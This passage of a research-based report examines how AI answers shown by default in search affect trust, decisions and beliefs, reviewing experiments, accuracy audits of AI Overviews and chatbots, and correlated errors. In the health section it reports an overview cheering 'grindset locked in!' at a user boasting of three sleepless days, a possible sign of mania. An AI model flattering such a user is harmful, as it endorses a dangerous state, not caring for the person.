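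People with and without a summary spent about the same time on the page. Those with a summary had more text to read, so they presumably gave the ordinary results less attention. This could partly explain how the summary persuaded them.

Real overviews may be less persuasive than these, because the researchers made every summary one-sided, but people may also pay more attention to answers to their own questions. Participants couldn't click on anything. They gave their opinions immediately after seeing the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted. It also doesn't show whether AI had anything to do with the change, since nobody saw the same summary presented as the work of a human editor.

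### Identical text with and without an AI label

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, isolated the effect of labeling text as AI-generated. They took text from real AI Overviews on nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some of their 4,927 American participants saw the text presented as AI-generated, and others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was.

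On average, people trusted the text less and were less willing to share it with a friend when they thought AI had written it. The difference in trust is less certain than the difference in sharing, because its statistical significance changed when Li and Aral tested it by a second method. If the difference in trust is real, default placement could reduce it, because a searcher who overlooks the label on an AI overview has no reason to trust the overview less than an ordinary result.

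Adding links to the AI text raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it just as much as valid ones. Chapekis and colleagues found that people rarely open an overview's sources, so links can make an overview look well supported even when it isn't.

People who often used AI search trusted the AI text more than people who rarely or never did. The experiment did not vary how much people had used AI search, so the reason is unclear. Trust may grow with exposure, in which case default placement would gradually raise it, or people who already trusted AI may use it more.

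Some participants also read Google's explanation of how overviews work, which covers their pros and cons and says that drawing on high-quality web pages reduces errors. Reading it had no effect on trust overall, but it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. These people are the most likely to be introduced to AI answers by default placement, and they may be especially open to reassurance from the company that provides the answers.

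### An assistant that is harder to avoid

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy, tested how an assistant affects decisions as it becomes harder to avoid. For BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States worked through scenarios designed to produce well-known errors of judgment. Chance determined which of four groups each person joined:

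- The first group had no AI.
- The second group could click to chat with Pip, an assistant based on Google's Gemini.
- The third group saw Pip's advice by default, according to BIT's summary.
- The fourth group had the same access as the third, but Pip asked questions to make them reflect instead of giving answers.

In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the local library offered a better room for free. Half had paid $300 that they could not get back, and half had paid $30. Without AI, those who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel. This is an example of the sunk-cost fallacy, which means letting money that is already gone influence a decision.

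Another scenario tested outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out. A taxi driver chose a route on which 11% of drivers arrive late over one on which 15% do. Without AI, people were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the 15% route next time if the passenger had missed a flight.

In a third scenario, participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online subscription for $125. Half also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for $125, which makes the combined subscription look like a bargain. Without AI, adding the decoy reduced the share choosing the online-only subscription by 10 percentage points.

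| Size of the bias, in percentage points | No AI | AI on request | AI "shown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost fallacy | 29 | 23 | 16 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 |
| Decoy effect | 10 | 18 | 30 |

Pip's advice was good in the first two scenarios and bad in the third. In the magazine scenario, it correctly explained that the decoy pushes people toward the $125 bundle, but still recommended the bundle. Participants' choices moved toward the advice in all three scenarios. They moved less when Pip was available on request, and for sunk costs and outcome bias that change was too small to rule out chance. More contact with an assistant seems to increase reliance on it, which helps people when the advice is good and harms them when it is bad.

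Pip could help even more when a question had a factual answer. Participants said whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was more or less than a randomly chosen 100 or 50,000, then estimated the number themselves. Without AI, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher among participants given 50,000 than among those given 100. The gap was only about 2,000 in the group that BIT describes as seeing the advice by default.

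But that description may be wrong. BIT writes on its methods page that people in this group had to message Pip at least once before answering each question. BIT's appendix also refers to "forcing participants to engage with AI", so the methods page is probably right. Compulsory use differs from default placement, because a searcher gets an overview without writing anything to the AI and can scroll past it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about required use than about answers that appear automatically.

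The compulsory chats also led more people to quit the survey. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished, compared with 83% of those who could ask Pip, 70% of those in the "shown" group and 65% of those with the reflective version. Finishers tended to be younger than those who quit, and were less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could greatly shrink or reverse some of its results.

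The reflective version did not clearly reduce any of these biases. BIT also detected no lasting effect from any version. When participants faced new sunk-cost and decoy scenarios without Pip, those who had used it did no better or worse than the others.

### Wrong advice, requested or automatic

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, come closer to comparing default placement with choice. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

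In a study of 843 people, those with access to AI could request its answer to each question. In the next study, of 853 people, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Both studies had comparison groups without AI, and in both, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Share of questions | On request: without AI → with AI | Automatic: without AI → with AI |
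|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% → 2% | 35% → 1% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% → 8% | 39% → 7% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 28% → 11% | 27% → 7% |
| Correct, money at stake | 27% → 16% | 27% → 14% |

AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in both studies. It also made people less accurate, so some must have given up correct answers they would otherwise have reached. In an earlier study in the series, in which people could also request the AI's answer, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with no money at stake.

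With no money at stake, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points when people could ask for advice and by 20 points when it appeared automatically. People who had to ask did so on 88% of the questions. If the advice affected only those questions, accuracy on them fell by about 19 points (17 ÷ 0.88), almost as much as with automatic advice. With money at stake, people asked on 76% of the questions, and the same calculation gives a loss of about 15 points, compared with 13 points when the advice was automatic.

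A wrong answer therefore seems to have done about as much damage whether or not people had asked for it. But this compares two separate studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them. The comparison could also easily have missed a difference of a few points in either direction.

Differences between people who request advice and those who don't also complicate the comparison. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 200 people could request AI advice on planning tasks. Those with more confidence in the AI requested advice more often and followed it more closely. Automatic advice also reaches people with less confidence in AI, so each answer might have less influence on average. The film studies showed little sign of this, perhaps because so many people requested advice that automatic advice reached few additional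 people.

Outside an experiment, people would probably ask an AI much less often, so automatic display could make a far larger difference. Suppose someone would ask an AI about 10 of every 100 hard questions, but a search engine shows her AI answers to 40 of them. If the answers are wrong and each one lowers her chance of being right by 20 percentage points, she will make two extra mistakes by asking and eight with automatic answers. The benefits of good answers would grow in the same way. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two experiments in which people took half as long with AI search tools as with ordinary search, and were about as accurate when the AI was right.

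Other studies confirm that wrong advice misleads people who did not request it, although these studies had no comparison group that received advice only on request. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more wrong decisions than people who saw none. When the wrong suggestion came without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision in 66% of cases and online participants in 76%, so expertise offered only limited protection.

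An automatic display may do less harm if it leaves the conclusion to the reader. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of help for people checking facts. When people saw only the evidence the AI found, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly. On claims it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, which is not a clear difference.

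### Do people learn to distrust a bad assistant?

If people noticed when a default assistant misled them, they could learn to ignore it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by having people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the correct answer in some groups and for the wrong answer in others.

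When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned to follow the reliable chatbot more often (67% of the time) than the unreliable one (21%). Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust tended to be high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

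Someone reading an AI Overview about medicine is closer to the group without feedback, because she may never find out that it was wrong. But Jones and colleagues also found conversations much more persuasive than a single line giving the AI's answer. An overview is fixed text that can't respond to a reader's objections, so it may be less persuasive than the chatbot was.

### What people say about trust

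In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, roughly half of Americans who had seen AI search summaries said they had at least some trust in them. The survey has no comparable figure for people who had never seen one, so it doesn't show that seeing the summaries created this trust.

In a YouGov survey of 1,167 American adults in February 2025, only 21% wanted search engines to present their findings as AI summaries by default. The figure was 51% among young men living in cities, though such a narrow group can't have included many respondents.

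Distrust of AI companies doesn't necessarily keep people from using their products. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a 2026 survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 59% didn't trust companies to manage the technology responsibly. People may distrust a company's motives and still expect its chatbot to give them a correct recipe.

How much people say they trust an assistant does seem related to whether they accept its mistakes. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed made-up patients with help from a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after each case. When the AI was wrong and they had initially disagreed with it, they switched to its diagnosis in 26% of cases if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. But when their trust was very low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses they had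 initially disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise.

This is a correlation in a small group of doctors, some of whom may have been both more trusting and less sure of themselves. It still suggests that if default placement raised trust, people would accept more errors but also be less likely to dismiss good answers.

Satisfaction is a poor measure of reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors. In one, people shopping for cars preferred AI search to ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Only two of the studies examined whether people suspected an error, and only six examined whether they checked the answer, so it is often unclear why someone accepted a wrong one.

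### Does trust in Google carry over?

People who have used Google for years may extend their trust in its search results to an AI answer on the same page. This could make an AI answer shown by default riskier than one from an unfamiliar company's chatbot, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Blanchard and colleagues note that a familiar brand could make it harder for people to judge how far to trust an AI system, and that researchers have hardly studied this. *Misplaced trust?* (2021) surveyed 2,012 German internet users about their trust in Google, but the survey took place in early 2020, years before AI Overviews existed.

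The experiment by Li and Aral offers indirect evidence that any trust people have in search results does not fully extend to text they know AI wrote. People rated identical text lower when it was labeled as AI, even though the page looked like a search engine's.

In another experiment, people's trust depended mostly on the human adviser. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser called in an AI to check the plan, and in others the AI monitored the conversation automatically. How the AI was brought in made no significant difference to how much people trusted the adviser, the AI or the two together. When the adviser made a mistake, people trusted the adviser less, but they did not trust the AI more for correcting it.

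Readers might similarly judge an overview mainly by what they think of Google and give little thought to the model behind it. The comparison is loose, though, because participants never used the AI themselves, and a search page has no human adviser.

Trust in a company can also involve several separate judgments. A reader could believe that Google is good at finding information but doubt that it has her interests at heart. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured such judgments separately for an assistant built into a Reddit page. The 270 participants considered the assistant more versatile when it displayed three functions instead of one, but this did not reliably increase any kind of trust. They all saw the assistant on Reddit, so the experiment cannot show whether the site affected their judgments.

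People can have good reason to trust a company's assistant because they trust the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, the tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though correct information was available elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. A customer could reasonably have expected both the chatbot and the rest of the site to reflect the airline's policy.

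To test directly whether trust in Google carries over to its AI answers, researchers could first ask people how much they trust the company. They could then show everyone the same AI answers, some of them wrong, under either Google's name or an unfamiliar one, chosen at random. If people who trusted Google accepted more errors under its name than under the unfamiliar one, and people who didn't trust it showed no such difference, trust in the company would be the likely reason.

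## How often are AI answers shown by default wrong?

Published error rates for AI answers range from under 3% to more than 50%, largely because the tests used different questions and definitions of error. Most tests of AI Overviews used harder or stranger questions than people usually type into Google.

### What counts as an error

An AI answer can be false. An overview gave the Bob Marley Museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The overview drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contained conflicting information.

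An answer can also contain an unsupported claim. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages did. A parent who opened the links could not find out whether the advice was right.

An AI answer can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. According to Android Authority, a Guardian investigation found overviews that listed standard ranges for liver tests without saying that the ranges vary with age, sex and ethnicity. A patient could compare her result with the wrong range and conclude that she was healthy. Google removed the overviews for the search phrases the investigation had flagged, but not for health searches in general.

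AI overviews can also mislead by how they frame a claim. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) studied searches from January 2026 about "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists regard as a plot to control residents. They found that 12.5% of the overviews on this topic treated the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Some of the searches used words a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation", so people who search in neutral terms may see this framing less often.

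An overview can be false even when its source is right. One included the false claim that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though the system had found the organization's website, which lists him as a member. Other overviews are correct, but the pages they link to don't support them. Accuracy and the share of answers supported by their links can therefore change in opposite directions, as they did in the best-known test of AI Overviews.

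### The Oumi test

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test Google's AI overviews with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI that each have one known answer. Oumi examined 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the overviews, and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct overviews whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

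These figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44). Overviews were wrong less often in February, but readers who checked the links would have been less likely to find confirmation of a correct answer.

Support was a stricter test than correctness. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it said, but it counted as fully supported only if the links backed every claim in it. Oumi also compared the claims only with the specific passages that Google's links point to, so a claim could fail even if another part of the same page confirmed it.

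Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. It prefers a version with about a quarter of the questions, which it has fact-checked. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That difference is large compared with an error rate of nine percent, and the reply doesn't address whether the questions reflect what people search for. OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so SimpleQA is harder than an ordinary set of factual questions. But its questions have short, settled answers, so it could not detect the kind of omission that might harm the woman who searched for ibuprofen.

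Another weakness is that AI models graded the answers. Oumi says it used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct, although it names GPT-4 elsewhere in the same account. It used its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the linked pages supported the answers. People checked only a small sample of these judgments, including 25 accurate overviews, and found few mistakes.

Agnoli and colleagues later had people recheck 100 verdicts from HallOumi, the public model on which HallOumi++ is based. The reviewers disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support that the model had missed. If HallOumi++ is also too strict, Oumi's figures overstate how often overviews lacked support. Strictness is less likely to explain the increase between October and February, because Oumi used the same method in both rounds.

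Oumi did not test whether people would have got better answers from the ordinary results, so an error rate of 9% could be an improvement on what they would otherwise have read.

### Support for individual claims

Xu and colleagues tested whether cited pages supported the overviews, but not whether the overviews were true. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 separate, checkable claims in overviews for trending queries from spring 2026. The pages contradicted 4.1% of all the claims or conflicted with one another about them, and the text the researchers retrieved did not address another 7.0%.

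The true rate may be lower than 11.0%. The crawler did not read social media posts or videos, and if these had backed every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would have been about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the rate, because the temperature had often changed by the time the crawler opened a forecast, so a correct overview could look wrong. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, graded these claims as well, but people who rechecked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 98.

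The 11% rate is far lower than Oumi's results, partly because it counts claims instead of overviews. The median overview in the sample made twelve claims, and only 41.9% of overviews had support for all their claims. The other 58% contained at least one unsupported claim, close to Oumi's 56% for correct answers in February. Oumi's rate per claim was still 33%, three times as high.

Unsupported claims also tended to cluster in the same overviews. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, about 75% of twelve-claim overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89¹²). The actual share was lower because some overviews had many unsupported claims and a large minority had none. In 2.7% of overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims.

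### Are the cited sites credible?

Xu and colleagues also found that overviews cited more credible sites than the other first-page results. Cited sites averaged 0.73 and first-page results 0.61 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and the public. *The Rise of AI Search* had reported the opposite for searches in 2024 and 2025, when overviews cited more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary search did.

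The earlier study used a coarser rating system, but that probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Xu and colleagues still found an advantage for overviews when they switched to ratings from the same organization. A more likely reason is that the studies used different queries and dates.

The comparison also depends on how far down the page a person looks. In Xu and colleagues' sample, half of the first-page links led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. But the top three ordinary results were slightly more credible than the overviews (0.75 versus 0.74). Agnoli and colleagues similarly found that, for health questions, the top five ordinary results scored a little higher than the overviews' sources on four of six measures of quality, and that overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD. For people who rarely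 look past the first few links, overviews probably don't offer better sources than those links do.

### Health answers

Agnoli and colleagues ran their audit from September 16 to 18, 2026, using 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with a doctor-written scoring guide for each question. Google returned an overview for 96% of them.

The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. These percentages measure points earned, so they don't mean that 46% of the overviews were false. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, and false or misleading statements for only 11%.

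Graders found false statements more often when they checked for specific ones. Of the 861 overviews given a general check for factual errors, 93% passed. For 2,065 overviews, the scoring guide named a specific inaccurate or dangerous claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days, and 22% of these overviews made at least one such claim. Overviews did better in emergencies, recommending care with the right urgency in 95% of 413 cases.

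Ordinary health searches might produce better scores. The median question was 31 words long, and some were whole conversations, although the main results held for single questions of 44 words or fewer. The doctors also wrote their guides for somewhat longer chatbot answers, which could lower the scores of short overviews. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and in a separate check it agreed with doctors slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

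After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that cited pages supported 57% of the statements that had a usable citation, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues had found support for 95% of health claims, but they checked only 74 overviews on trending searches, which were mostly much simpler.

In the September audit, overviews with links scored no higher on accuracy and completeness than those without, and better-supported overviews didn't score higher either, so readers can't assume that an overview with many links is more likely to be right. About 9% of overviews had no links, and the share was 18% for questions where a bad answer could do the most harm.

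In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues hand-graded answers to more ordinary questions, taken from 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. They found that 97% of the overviews were relevant. But when Google also showed a featured snippet, a passage copied from a single page, the two were inconsistent 33% of the time. In those cases, at least one was presumably wrong or incomplete, but the comparison can't show which.

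Only 11% of the overviews contained a medical safeguard. This figure can't be converted into an error rate, because a missing safeguard could be dangerous in an answer about medicine during pregnancy but hardly matters in an answer about when babies start to smile.

Some dangerous replies contain no factual claim to check. PBS reported that an AI overview replied "grindset locked in!" when a tester for Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, boasted of going three days without sleep. Going that long without sleep can be a sign of mania.

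### News and election answers

Larger tests of news and election answers have mostly covered chatbots. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A third study, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven assistants, including AI Overviews. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes that study's results, based on a report by the American public radio network NPR.

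| Test and date | Assistants | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, published October 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Any significant issue | 45% |
| News, published October 2025 | The same four | Major inaccuracy | 20% |
| Elections, published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Any factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Voting logistics, October 2026 | AI Overviews, AI Mode, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity | Wrong or outdated information | 13.9% |
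| Voting logistics, October 2026 | The same seven | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

The EBU found significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of missing or misleading attributions. This matters for default placement because the power button on Android phones opens Gemini. But in the BBC's own tests, the share of the assistants' answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in less than a year.

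In the voting study, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The overall rate for the seven assistants was 13.9%. If they all answered the same number of questions, the other four, including AI Overviews, averaged about 7%, though the rate for AI Overviews alone could be higher or lower. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of the findings.

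Even a small error in an answer about voting can matter. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines and ballot rules differ between states and sometimes between counties, so an answer that is correct for one voter can cause another to miss a deadline.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more useful for judging default placement because it compares AI summaries with ordinary search results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were worded as if the story were true.

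Chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, taken together, corrected it most of the time but left it unchallenged more often than chatbots or ordinary results did. Google's overviews usually corrected the story and Bing's summaries usually did not, so the combined result may be unfair to Google. The scoring also favored ordinary results, because a results page failed only if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood, and a reader could still open a bad link on a page that passed. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the "failed" answers offered useful context.

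### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's automatic summaries of iPhone notifications show how a default feature can attribute an error to a trusted source. In December 2024, Apple's software condensed several BBC alerts into a summary with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. The following month, the software produced another summary that named Luke Littler as the world darts champion before he had played the final.

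The false headlines appeared as notifications from the BBC's app, so readers could reasonably think BBC journalists had written them. After the BBC complained, Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. It restored them later that year with a warning that they could change a headline's meaning. We know about these cases because people noticed and reported them. They don't show what share of Apple's summaries were wrong, since nobody counted the accurate ones.

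### The error rate of an ordinary search

Calculating how often ordinary searches produce a wrong overview would require three figures for each kind of search: its share *s* of all searches, the proportion *a* of those searches that return an overview, and the proportion *e* of those overviews that are wrong. The overall rate is the sum of *s* × *a* × *e* across all kinds of search.

The audits estimate the error rate *e* for questions their researchers chose, such as difficult trivia or long medical questions. A different mix of questions can give a very different rate. If overviews were wrong on 2% of easy questions and 15% of hard ones, the overall error rate would be 8.5% when half of overviews answered hard questions, but 3.3% when only a tenth did. Press estimates of millions of wrong answers an hour apply Oumi's 9% to searches that are probably much easier on average than the questions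 Oumi used.

Xu and colleagues came closer to real behavior by using trending searches, but these leave out most everyday questions. Their audit also measured whether answers were supported, not whether they were accurate.

A better sample would be drawn at random from the searches people make on phones and computers. A search made by a thousand people should be a thousand times as likely to be chosen as a search made by one. Researchers would need to save each overview when the person sees it, because identical searches seconds apart can produce different answers. Experts could then grade false statements, unsupported claims and harmful omissions separately. They should also grade the top ordinary results for the same searches, to show whether the overviews have more or fewer of these problems.

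If about 5% of overviews are wrong, a sample of about 1,800 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. The 396 people who saw Google as usual in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment would have received about 16,000 overviews in two weeks, based on 98 searches each and an overview on 42% of them. Separate estimates for health or voting would take more searches, because each subject makes up a small share of the total.

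Google could draw such a sample from its own records. Responding to the study of conspiracy theories, the company said that "the vast majority" of overviews are accurate, but gave no figure.

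## How do errors spread when many people share one assistant?

In April 2026, technology sites reported that Google's AI Overviews were producing hundreds of millions of wrong answers a day. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, put the total at 225 billion a year, which comes from multiplying three numbers:

5 trillion searches × 50% showing an overview × 9% of overviews wrong = 225 billion

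This is a count of exposure. Estimating how many errors people believe takes a fourth number, the share of wrong answers they accept:

errors believed = searches × share showing an AI answer × error rate × share accepted

### The weakest inputs

The number of searches is fairly secure. *The Rise of AI Search* puts it at nearly 6 trillion a year, which would raise the total by less than a fifth. The share showing an overview makes more difference:

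| Share of 5 trillion searches showing an overview | Wrong overviews a year if 9% are wrong | If 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 13.7% (trending queries, 2026) | 62 billion | 14 billion |
| 42% (field experiment, 2026) | 189 billion | 42 billion |
| 50% (Chandler's assumption) | 225 billion | 50 billion |
| 67% (fixed set of queries, United States, 2025) | 302 billion | 67 billion |

The 13.7% is almost certainly too low for everyday searches. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, 51.5% of 5,000 queries from real users returned an overview, compared with only 8.1% of trending queries. Chandler's 50% is therefore reasonable. TechSpot's estimate of more than 57 million wrong answers an hour is about twice Chandler's, mainly because TechSpot treated every search as if it showed an overview.

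The error rate is much less certain. The 9% comes from a test of difficult trivia, and nobody outside Google has measured the rate for ordinary searches. If that rate were 2%, every total in the table would fall by more than three-quarters.

Chandler's estimate doesn't account for how often people believe the errors. In experiments where people have to give an answer, they often adopt the AI's mistake, as tutors did in two-thirds of cases in one study. At home, however, many people never read the overview. If 42% of searches show an overview and 9% of overviews are wrong, people would believe 19 billion errors a year if they accepted 10% of them, and 113 billion if they accepted 60%. With a 2% error rate and 10% acceptance, the total would be about 4 billion. Plausible guesses about the error rate and acceptance can therefore change the result 27-fold, while raising the share of searches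 that show an overview from 42% to 67% increases it by a factor of 1.6.

The inputs also affect one another, because the share of people who accept an error depends on how believable it is. Few people probably accepted Google's suggestion to put glue on pizza, but a slightly wrong dose of a medicine is easy to believe. A share measured on one kind of error could be badly wrong for the other.

### What people would have believed anyway

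Even a perfect count of errors believed would overstate the harm, because people also pick up false beliefs from ordinary search results. The number that matters is the excess:

excess errors = searches × share showing an AI answer × (*w*₁ − *w*₀)

Here *w*₁ is the share of people who hold a wrong belief after a search with an overview, and *w*₀ is the share who would have held one after the same search without the overview. If overviews prevent more wrong beliefs than they cause, the excess is negative.

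Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) measured part of this difference in *Can You Tell Me?* They had 261 people research one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain. One group got ordinary links, and another got links below an AI overview. The researchers had instructed the AI to give the wrong answer. Of the people who got only links, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who also got the wrong overview.

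Out of 100 people given the wrong overview, about 57 answered wrongly, but about 34 would have done so with links alone. The overview accounts for the other 23, so it misled roughly a third of the people who would otherwise have been right. That share is a useful estimate of how often people trying to answer a question accept a wrong overview.

The ordinary results did badly partly because they favored "yes" answers, even though two of the three treatments don't work. Snippets that said only that a treatment works were about twice as common as snippets that said only that it doesn't, and people rarely clicked the second kind. On easier questions, *w*₀ would be lower, so more people would have correct beliefs that a wrong overview could change.

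Bink and colleagues didn't test correct overviews, so their experiment shows only the harm, not any benefit. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) has figures for both. On four routine tasks, people made the right decision 95.3% of the time with AI search and 92.3% with ordinary search. On a fifth task, designed to make the AI err, they were right 47% of the time with AI search and 93% with ordinary search.

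AI search therefore gained 3 percentage points when the AI did well and lost 46 when it did badly. If a share *e* of all searches were like the fifth task, the two effects would cancel when

3 × (1 − *e*) = 46 × *e*

which gives *e* = 6.1%. Below that, AI search would leave people better informed overall. With overviews on 42% of 5 trillion searches, an error rate of 9% would produce about 30 billion extra wrong beliefs a year, and an error rate of 3% would prevent about 32 billion. These totals are only an illustration, because the 3-point gain could be due to chance and the participants were using an early AI search tool for shopping decisions. But they show that a modest change in the error rate could decide whether overviews do harm or good on balance.

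Ordinary search is less accurate than language models on some subjects. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) found that search engines correctly answered 50–70% of health questions and language models about 80%. But the search engines often failed because their results didn't address the question, which may leave a reader uninformed without giving her a false belief.

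Some errors in overviews may also have replaced errors in featured snippets. Hu and colleagues compared the two on pregnancy and baby care. Most of the conflicts they found were over numbers, and only 1.8% of all pairs flatly contradicted each other.

### A thousand people with one question

The calculations so far give averages, which don't depend on whether people make the same mistake or different ones. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, and each believes the answer they get. In the first case, everyone consults a different source, and each source has a 9% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About 90 people will end up wrong, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.09 × 0.91), or about 9, so the number will usually be between 72 and 108.

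In the second case, all 1,000 people consult one system that is wrong on 9% of questions and gives everyone the same answer. On any one question, the expected number of people who end up wrong is still 90, but the actual number is either zero, with a 91% chance, or all 1,000, with a 9% chance.

Each person runs the same 9% risk in both cases, but people can help one another less when they share a source. Suppose the woman who searched for ibuprofen asks two friends what they found and goes with the majority. If all three used unrelated sources, the chance that at least two got the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is 2.3%. If all three read the same overview, the chance is still 9%, and their agreement will make her more confident.

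Correlated errors also matter when harm depends on how many people make the same mistake at once. Ninety voters with a wrong registration deadline might not affect a local election, but a thousand could. Xu and colleagues suggest that a surge of overviews about one event would matter more during an election or a public-health emergency than during a sports tournament. But a mistake that reaches a thousand people is also more likely to reach someone who recognizes it and complains.

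Real cases fall between these two extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always coincide, the standard deviation for *n* people with error rate *p* is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*])

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it from 9 to 91 in the example. The effective number of sources is *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*], so the 1,000 sources then protect against a shared mistake about as well as ten unrelated ones.

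*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the errors of copies of the same language model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies forecasting together were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The copies tended to be right or wrong together, and a market of ten copies was no more accurate than one copy alone.

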